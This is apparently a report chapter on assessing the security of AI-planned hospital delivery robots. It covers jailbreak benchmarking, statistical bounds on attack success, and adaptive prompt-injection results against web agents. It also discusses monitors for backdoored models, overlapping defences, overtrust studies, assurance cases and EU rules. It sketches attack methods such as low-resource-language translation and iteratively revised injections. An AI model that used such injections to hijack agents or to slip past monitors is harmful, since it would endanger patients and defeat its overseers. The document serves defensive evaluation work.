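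An attack's measured success rate depends on how researchers define success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks on three small language models. One jailbreak translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% when a judging model also had to find the answer specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

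### The bound for zero failures

Suppose an attack has the same chance p of success in every trial. The chance that n independent trials all fail is then (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a series of tests with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

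| Trials with no successful attack | Highest true rate the record allows |
|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So RuleGraph's results are consistent with a true rate of up to 4.2%, and RoboGuard's with one of up to 8.2%. The uncertainty for RuleGraph is larger than its bound suggests, because its 70 requests are ten phrasings each of seven harmful behaviours. If a defence that stops one phrasing of a behaviour always stops the other nine, the test amounts to seven independent trials, and the bound rises to 35%. The right bound is probably between 4.2% and 35%.

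The same formula applies to false alarms. TrustVLA, the monitor for backdoored models, raised none in 2,000 clean runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.15%. If each delivery is comparable to one of those runs, a robot that makes 40 deliveries a day could have a false alarm about every 17 days. Random sampling is at least a plausible assumption here, because the patients and trolleys a robot encounters aren't positioned to trigger an alarm.

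### Attackers look for the worst case

The bound from the test results covers attacks drawn from the same pool as the tests, but an attacker trying to make the defence fail can search outside that pool and keep whatever works.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on whether the attacker retries and adapts. Researchers tested prompt injections on seven web agents, using 1,024 tasks. The original injections worked against GPT-5.5 in only five tasks (0.49%), and the standard statistical upper bound on that rate was about 1%. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised the injection based on the agent's responses, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 65.23% of tasks. The rate was 30.66% against Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and 79–95% against the other five.

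The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found the same with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest one that testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the attacks on some office tasks and tested them on others, so success didn't depend on knowing the exact task. The attacks also worked on travel, banking and messaging tasks.

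Researchers rarely test robot defences against attacks adapted to them. *RoboSafe* (2025), for example, reports that harmful actions went ahead only 5.22% of the time under a role-playing jailbreak. But other researchers had published that jailbreak earlier, and nobody had adapted it to RoboSafe.

A short test can also end before a persistent attacker would have succeeded. In the contest that *LLMail-Inject* (2025) analyses, the teams that eventually succeeded had first failed an average of 89 times against a text classifier and 506 times against a language model acting as judge. The number of failures varied enormously between teams, and many needed far fewer attempts than average. Public competitions run much longer than a typical robot test. CAISI helped analyse one with more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, or about 19,000 per model.

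For 6,000 failed injection attempts, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate. After that many attempts had failed, Willison (2026) acknowledged that training against injection seemed to make these attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

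### How risk grows with attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. RuleGraph's record is less reassuring for the same reason. If the true success rate per attempt were 4.2%, an attacker would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 70.

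A model that refuses a harmful request once may answer it when the request is repeated, even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2, an old model. It refused all of them at the first attempt. After 100 attempts at each, the judging model had classified at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests.

Published rates show that real attempts are often not independent. The table compares measured rates with those the formula predicts. The measured rates come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* for Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, Anthropic for GPT-5.6 Sol, and CAISI for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced most of these, but the table is meant only to show the pattern.

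| Model | One attempt | Many attempts, measured | Many attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The measured rates are lower mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack works half the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, its average success rate is 5%. With that average, the formula predicts a 99.4% chance of success after 100 attempts, but the attack succeeds in only one of the ten scenarios.

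A low average success rate for attacks should not reassure someone using a robot in a vulnerable scenario, because an attacker who can choose where to attack will choose that scenario. In July 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 5 operating a graphical interface, in which an attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Only 0.54% of attempts succeeded, about 15 in total, but they were all in one scenario. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine would have been broken at least once. The attacker's success rate in the one vulnerable scenario was about 7.5%, which gives a 54% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

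Test results also justify less confidence when attempts are clustered. In browser tests of Opus 5 with safeguards on, none of 1,290 attempts succeeded, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The upper bound on the success rate would be 0.23% if all the attempts were independent. But if the attempts within a scenario succeed or fail together, it is safer to count each scenario as one trial, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% of scenarios.

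Not every test shows clustering. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts on a very small open model were close to independent. With the most effective type of attack, about half of single attempts worked, and the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 99.6%. It was 93.6% if the attacker sent the same prompt each time.

An attacker who revises injections after failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. With GPT-5.5's original rate of 0.49%, 64 independent attempts would succeed in about 27% of tasks, but *BrowseSafe++* measured 65%. Differences between tasks could only have lowered the 27%, so the revisions must have made the injections more effective. For Sonnet 5, the formula predicts 73%, but the measured rate was 31%. Since the formula can overestimate or underestimate success, evaluators should measure it after 1,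 10 and 100 attempts instead of calculating it from a single rate.

### Two defences with a shared weakness

Hospitals can combine defences, but the benefit depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Suppose a planner goes along with 10% of attacks, and a checker approves 10% of the plans it should block. If these failures are independent, the share of attacks that get past both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

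Now suppose that half of each one's misses have a shared cause, such as a person missing from the map. In 5% of attacks, both defences fail together. In the other 95%, each has a separate failure rate of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. The total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 5.3%

Together, the two defences let through about five times as many attacks as multiplying their miss rates suggests, although each defence is as good as before. A third defence with the same shared weakness would lower the total only to 5.0%. Reducing the overlap would help more. If only a tenth of the misses had a shared cause, two defences would let through 1.8%.

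A checker that runs on the same model as the planner is likely to fail in many of the same cases, because wording that misleads one may mislead the other. Liu and colleagues warn that such a checker may repeat the planner's vulnerability, as may one that shares similar prompts or the same corrupted world state with the planner. RoboGuard removes one shared cause by keeping the user's request away from the model that writes the rules. But in its main tests, GPT-4o was both the planner and the rule writer, and both roles relied on the same map. Using a different model for one role would reduce the overlap that comes from sharing a model, but reducing the overlap that comes from sharing a map would require a separate sensor.

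Defences that act at different points don't necessarily fail independently. Anthropic describes its browser safeguards, the probe and the classifier, as layers that "fail independently". An attacker has to get past both, but an injection that imitates a routine office request may get past the probe and also lead to an action that seems harmless enough to get past the classifier. To test for independence, evaluators would have to run the same attacks against each layer separately and compare the rate at which both fail with the product of their individual failure rates. The browser results give only the combined rate.

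### What a sound evaluation reports

A robot's evaluation should show where an attack stopped. Liu and colleagues propose two rates for this:

planning-stage success = attacked tasks in which the plan serves the attacker's goal ÷ all attacked tasks

physical-stage success = attacked tasks in which the final physical state meets that goal ÷ all attacked tasks

If an attack changes the delivery robot's plan in 60 of 100 deliveries and causes the intended harm in 15, reporting only the 15% harm rate would hide the fact that the attacker usually controlled the plan. Some attacks may have failed to cause harm only because the robot's arm was clumsy, so a better arm could raise the harm rate without any change in the robot's security. The harm rate can also be higher than the rate of changed plans. If an attacker falsifies the map, the robot may drive into someone while following a plan that looks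 sensible.

The table lists what a hospital should ask to see. Most of the measures come from Liu and colleagues and are applied here to the delivery robot.

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Adaptive attack | Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts by an attacker who knows the defence, with the access the attacker had |
| Planning stage | Share of attacked deliveries in which the plan serves the attacker |
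| Physical stage | Share of attacked deliveries that end in the intended harm |
| Benign task success | Share of ordinary deliveries completed, with and without the defence |
| False stops | Stops per 100 ordinary deliveries when there was no hazard |
| Delay | Typical and longest time the defence takes to decide |
| Recovery | Share of stopped deliveries that the robot safely resumes or hands over, and how long this takes |

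Evaluators should consider the measures together because a defence can do well on one by failing another. A robot that refuses every delivery has an attack success rate of zero but delivers nothing. A check that usually takes 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes two seconds has a low average time, but a two-second check may finish too late to prevent a collision. Evaluators should also test attacks on tasks that the robot completes when nobody interferes, or they may count its ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

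Calling an attack "adaptive" doesn't show that it is strong. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking model had ten turns and was told after each whether it had succeeded. In early experiments it did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn. The researchers then raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26% by optimizing the attacker's prompts. A useful report would compare an adaptive attack with independent repeats, so that readers can tell a strong defence from an attacker that gained nothing from feedback.

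Averages across different harms can also mislead. CAISI's average success rate of 57% covered five attacks, some of which succeeded far more often than others. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. A hospital should see separate figures for a wasted trip and for a drug that reaches the wrong patient.

Liu and colleagues recommend testing at three levels. Simulation allows thousands of repeatable trials, but it often idealizes the robot's vision, movement, communication delays and stopping. At the second level, researchers check whether an attack still works through real sensors, for example by printing an adversarial pattern and photographing it from an angle. Finally, they test the complete robot, using low speeds, soft targets and an independent emergency stop to keep the test safe. Real-robot tests usually include few trials, so their statistical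 bounds are loose. They are mainly useful for showing whether the simulation left out something important. If a defence fails much more often on the robot than in simulation, the large number of simulated trials is no longer good evidence of a low failure rate.

### Why field testing can't establish rare harms

A hospital might hope to settle the question by running the robot for a long time and counting accidents. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the research organization RAND how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety this way. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound gives the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a car's rate is no higher:

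3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = about 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected, if its true rate equals the human rate.

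When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles with no deaths. The cars' true death rate could still have been as high as 230 per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate. They concluded that test-driving alone can't show that cars are safe enough, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they go on sale. Test-driving is more practical for common events. A few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

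By the same calculation, a hospital would need about three million deliveries without a serious injury to show that a delivery robot seriously injures someone in fewer than one in a million deliveries. At 40 deliveries a day, one robot would take 205 years and a fleet of 100 would take about two. The maker would probably update the model in that time, and the earlier deliveries would then be weaker evidence about the new version.

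Field records are even less informative about attacks. Three million safe deliveries in a hospital where nobody attacked the robots would show little about how they behave under attack.

### What a proof adds

Engineers don't need to test a large model on every input if a small component controls whether its commands reach the motors, because they can prove what that component does. RoboGuard's theorem covers every plan, and the barrier condition applies to every movement command. These proofs don't rely on a sample of attacks, so an attacker can't defeat them by finding an attack outside the sample.

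A proof still leaves its assumptions to check. If each can fail, then whatever the connection between the failures,

chance of the harm ≤ q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …

where each q is the chance that one assumption fails. Suppose a safety filter needs a correct distance, working brakes and an answer on time. If these fail in at most 10, 1 and 1 of every 10,000 deliveries, the filter allows a collision in at most 12. Unlike the multiplication for two defences, this sum doesn't require independence.

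Testing can establish some of these numbers. A test rig that makes one stop a minute could complete 3,000 stops in 50 hours, and if the brakes never failed, the results would put their failure rate below 0.1% for the loads and floors tested. Engineers should include the heaviest load in these tests. An attacker, unlike a brake fault, can search for ways to falsify the distance, so no fixed q describes that risk. Even without an attacker, AEGIS sometimes misjudged an obstacle's position, and its proof then gave no protection.

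Trials also give a poor estimate of how many rules the designers forgot, because the same people usually choose the hazards to test. Liu and colleagues consider incomplete rules the main bottleneck in checking plans. They recommend combining formal rules with a model's judgement and a record of where each fact in the world state came from. The model might detect a danger that no rule covers, such as an oven left on with its door open. But if the model and the formal checker rely on the same false information, both can approve the same dangerous plan.

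## What trust in deployment requires

Few nurses will read a test report before they load a robot's tray. Most will go by how the robot has behaved so far, what colleagues think of it and how busy the ward is. A hospital therefore has to gather good evidence about its robot and make sure staff use it in line with that evidence.

### Trustworthiness, trust, reliance and confidence

A robot's trustworthiness is how dependably it does its job without causing harm, including when someone attacks it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that another person or a machine will help them reach a goal when they are vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as handing the robot a drug and walking away. Confidence is belief in proportion to evidence, so 3,000 clean trials justify more confidence than 35.

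Trust influences whether people rely on a robot, but so do other factors. A nurse may trust the robot but carry the saline by hand because the lift is slow, or distrust it but use it because no porter is free. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that staff trust the robot, and no evidence that they should trust it.

Lee and See describe two ways reliance can go wrong. In misuse, people rely on a machine for more than it can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In disuse, people reject a machine that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

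Trust is well calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. It should also be specific to a function. A nurse who has watched a robot steer around beds for a month has good reason to trust its steering, but not its ability to tell two drugs apart.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If staff trust a robot because it seems friendly, their trust is unwarranted by this standard, even if the robot happens to be safe.

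### People who followed a failing robot

The best-known experiment on excessive trust in robots took place at Georgia Tech. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

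Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a test in which all 26 participants followed a robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. In smaller follow-up tests, a researcher told participants that the robot had broken down, and some still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Most of the volunteers were students, and they may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. The robot also had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. The researchers suspect that people under time pressure saw it as an authority figure, since participants in their earlier simulations had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes.

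Newer experiments suggest that an emergency isn't necessary. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people to identify enemies and civilians in briefly shown images during a simulated drone mission. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. People who reversed their answers had been less sure to begin with, so a nurse who half remembers a room number may be easier to mislead than one who has just read it.

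Attentive behavior can also lead people to trust a robot that performs poorly. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched for marked cubes with a Unitree Go2 robot dog that a hidden researcher controlled. The dog was either good or bad at finding cubes, and it either followed the student and celebrated finds or kept its distance. It then recommended answers to nine puzzles, and five of those answers were wrong. Students followed the wrong answers from the inept but attentive dog about as often as those from the competent one.

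Manor and colleagues suggest building attentiveness into robots so that workers keep trusting them despite occasional errors. This would be a mistake in a hospital, because workers' trust would depend less on whether the robot is trustworthy. An intruder who controls a robot can make it behave attentively.

Feedback seems to help people judge when to trust an AI adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people five conversations with a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they went along with the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. The advisers were chatbots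 rather than robots, but the same kind of feedback is easy to give for robots. If a robot takes a drug to the wrong room, the nurse who sent it should be told the same day.

Other studies found people more cautious. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that froze, misplaced pieces or failed to grip them. Repeated failures lowered trust, but less when the robot acknowledged them. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes an experiment in which older adults trusted a robot less after it made a medication error, however humanlike it was. In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants often questioned a robot's ethical advice, and none reported following it blindly.

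The difference may be that people could see a dropped puzzle piece, whereas Holbrook's participants never learned who had been right. Staff can't see most security weaknesses, such as backdoors, so each successful delivery raises their trust even though the weakness remains. They can learn from experience how reliable a robot is on an ordinary day, but the hospital has to judge its resistance to attack in some other way.

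### Five conditions for relying on a countermeasure

A hospital could require five things before it relies on a countermeasure:

1. The hospital has stated which attackers and harms the countermeasure is for.
2. The assumptions behind it hold on the ward.
3. It has survived adaptive attacks by testers independent of its maker.
4. If it fails, something else limits the harm.
5. The hospital can stop relying on it.

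If all five conditions hold, it is reasonable to rely on the countermeasure against that threat, at that site, until something changes. If the threat is unstated, nobody can tell what the tests showed. If an assumption fails, the tests or proofs don't apply to that site. Without adaptive testing, the countermeasure may have a good record only because the attacks were weak. The last two conditions are needed because a countermeasure can meet the first three and still fail.

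Attackers don't limit themselves to the threats a hospital lists, but the hospital can define a threat by its effect. For an emergency stop, the threat might be "the wheels turn when they shouldn't, for whatever reason". A hospital can't reasonably test a filter only against signs and then rely on it against forged database records.

Assumptions are harder to check than the condition implies, because they change by the hour. No inspection before the robot enters service can cover every arrangement of beds and visitors. But the robot can check some assumptions as it works, for example by testing its brakes each morning, and the hospital can record the rest as doubts.

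A small robot maker may not be able to afford independent adaptive testing, but several hospitals with the same robot could share the cost. Passing proves only that those testers failed to break the system. A component with a mathematical proof still needs this testing, because the proof's assumptions may not hold.

Containment requires a second countermeasure to limit the harm when the first fails, but the second can also fail and would need a third, and so on. The chain should end with something simple that doesn't depend on the robot's software, such as motors too weak to crush a hand, or a nurse who checks the drug against the prescription at the bedside. Where no such safeguard exists, as with a humanoid that lifts patients, the condition isn't met and the hospital should not use the robot for that task.

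The fifth condition may be the hardest to meet. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, warn that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may take physical work at many sites. A permanent network link would make this quicker, but would give attackers another way in. They also note that people lose the practical skill to do a job once machines do it. A hospital that has dismissed its porters can't stop relying on its robots, even if the contract allows it. The hospital could keep some porters and run the ward without robots one day a month, but this would reduce the saving that justified the robots, so the expense should be counted when deciding whether to buy them.

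### An assurance case for the delivery robot

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It puts the five conditions in a form other people can check. For example, the hospital's main claim might be that a visitor without a staff login can't use the delivery robot to injure someone or send a drug to the wrong patient. The claim assumes the visitor can put up signs, speak to the robot, leave notes that reach the stock records, and carry a phone or laptop.

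| Part | Claim | Argument | Evidence needed | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steps** | Outside text can't change the destination or load | The planner writes its program before any outside text arrives, and the destination comes from a signed request | Review of the interpreter's code, and independent attacks on it | The interpreter may tag an untrusted value as trusted |
| **Permissions** | The robot can open only what this delivery needs | Ordinary software checks every tool call | A test of each forbidden call | The template may allow too much |
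| **Movement** | The robot stops before it can hit anyone | A filter limits speed according to the measured distance | Proof for the filter, brake tests with the heaviest load, sensor tests on the ward | A glass door or false reading may make the distance wrong |
| **Software** | The robot runs only approved software | Secure boot and authenticated pairing keep out changes | Attempts to load altered files and to pair without permission | The approved software may contain a flaw |
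| **Fallback** | A wrong delivery doesn't become a wrong dose | A nurse scans each drug at the bedside, and porters can replace the robot | Scan records, and practice days without robots | Staff may skip the scan on a busy night |

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that many of those preparing its safety case assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The doubts column partly guards against this, especially if somebody with no stake in the purchase fills it in.

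The case also has to change with the robot. Each event below undermines particular parts of it.

| Event | What the hospital must re-examine | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher publishes a Bluetooth flaw in the robot | Software, and with it steps, permissions and movement | Fallback |
| The maker updates the planner's model | Measured results that depended on the old model, such as benign task success and delay | Steps, permissions and movement, if the software that enforces them is unchanged |
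| The hospital connects a drug cabinet as a new tool | Steps, because the planner reads the tool's description, and permissions | Movement |
| The robot starts to carry heavier loads | Movement, because the brake tests no longer apply | Steps, permissions and software |
| The hospital cuts its night porters | Fallback | The other four |

The Bluetooth flaw does the most damage because an intruder who takes over the robot can replace the programs behind steps, permissions and movement all at once. Three of the five parts listed separately in the table therefore depend on the software claim. The hospital should take the robot off the ward until the maker fixes such a flaw.

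The model update does less damage if ordinary software fixes the steps and permissions, because a worse planner will then fail more deliveries but gain no new powers. A hospital that relied on its model's trained resistance to injection would have to repeat the attack tests after every update.

### What the rules require, and from when

The law requires less than this, and some of it has not yet taken effect. Some rules require evidence of security, but others require evidence only of physical safety.

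| Rule | Applies from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Physical safety, including under attacks that could create a hazard |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Security |
| EU AI Act, for AI in machinery | Through a further legal act due by 2 August 2028 | Both, depending on the act's wording |
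| ISO 10218:2025, for industrial robots | Published in 2025, voluntary | Physical safety, and security where it affects safety |
| ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that balance | In development | Physical safety |
| US standards agency NIST's work on agents | In development, voluntary | Security |

The Machinery Regulation matters most for a delivery robot. The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that it replaces an older directive and addresses software, autonomy and cybersecurity. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the regulation's third annex requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that would lead to a hazardous situation. This covers an attack that drives the robot into someone, but not one that only leaks patients' names.

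The Cyber Resilience Act covers the leak too, because it applies to products with digital elements whether or not they can hurt anyone. From December 2027, makers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, so whether it covers a robot depends largely on how the maker classifies it.

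An amendment to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). It set later dates for the rules on high-risk AI to apply, which AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* gives as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. The amendment also removed the Act's direct technical duties for machinery. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

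Even then, the requirements may not apply to the planner. The preamble to the amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that AI performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended solely for automation or convenience doesn't count. Vision software sold to detect people would qualify, but a planner sold to automate deliveries might not, even though an attacker would be more likely to target the planner. The preamble only helps to interpret the law, so a maker can't tell from this passage alone whether its planner is covered.

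In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, European trade union leaders Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the gap before 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a colleague, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver gets no explanation and has no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Makers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

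They are right about the AI-specific duties, but the gap is only partial because, as EUROGIP points out, the Machinery Regulation's essential safety requirements still apply in full. In May, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised makers to assess risks by current technical standards until harmonized ones exist, and to consider current scientific knowledge to avoid liability. For a robot sold in 2027, that knowledge would plausibly include the published attacks on robot planners.

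The ISO standards add little for this hospital. ISO 10218 excludes healthcare robots, and the work on balancing robots concerns industrial machines. Alt and colleagues also note that existing robot safety standards deal with immediate harm from impact, so like a safety filter, they don't cover harm from a wrong drug. In the United States, NIST began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026 and is studying how agents should prove their identity and authority. This is close to what a tool-connected robot needs, but the initiative creates no legal duty.

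### Reporting incidents and flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report a vulnerability once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also report severe security incidents on a similar timetable. The duty covers products sold before the Act's other requirements apply, including robots already on hospital wards.

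The duty doesn't apply to a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has yet exploited. Whether a report of such a flaw is handled well depends on the maker, as Unitree's silence over UniPwn showed. From December 2027, makers will need a contact point and a policy for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and maker agree when to publish. A hospital buying before then can put the same terms in its contract, along with a deadline for telling customers about flaws.

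The AI Act has its own duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists this duty as subject to a grace period. For AI in machinery, much will depend on what the Commission carries over from the Act.

None of these duties would cover an incident in which a poster diverts a delivery without hurting anyone. Such near misses are the least harmful way for a hospital to learn about real attacks, but the record of attacks in the field will stay empty unless staff report them. For a report to be useful, the robot has to keep the request, the outside text it read, its plan, the commands it carried out and its software versions. It should store these where an intruder on the robot can't alter them, with patients' details removed where possible.

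### When several suppliers share a failure

Suppose a visitor's note gets into a stock record, the planner follows it, the robot's permissions are too broad, and a patient receives the wrong drug. One company supplied the model, another the robot and a third the stock database, and the hospital wrote the permissions. Gong and colleagues stress that a failure can start in one layer of a robot's system and surface in another, so the company whose product visibly failed may not be the one whose product had the weakness.

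The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* assigns work on resisting injection to model developers, and access restrictions, monitoring and logs to the organisations that deploy agents. Users decide what to permit. Making each party responsible for what it controls is sensible, but it also suits the developers because it leaves much of the burden with their customers. Ståhl and Romani want accountability to rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology, not with workers. On this view, the nurse who approved the delivery should not take the blame for a forged record that the screen displayed as genuine.

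EU liability law helps the injured patient. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers makers of defective components as well as makers of the whole machine. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. A court can also presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

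The hospital can become a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation if it substantially modifies the robot, including through software. Connecting the robot to a drug cabinet might count as a substantial modification if the maker never planned for it and the connection created a hazard that needed new protection. The hospital should get the maker's written agreement before it adds a tool. Its contracts should also specify which supplier keeps which logs and for how long. Otherwise, the company with the most to lose may hold the only record of an incident.
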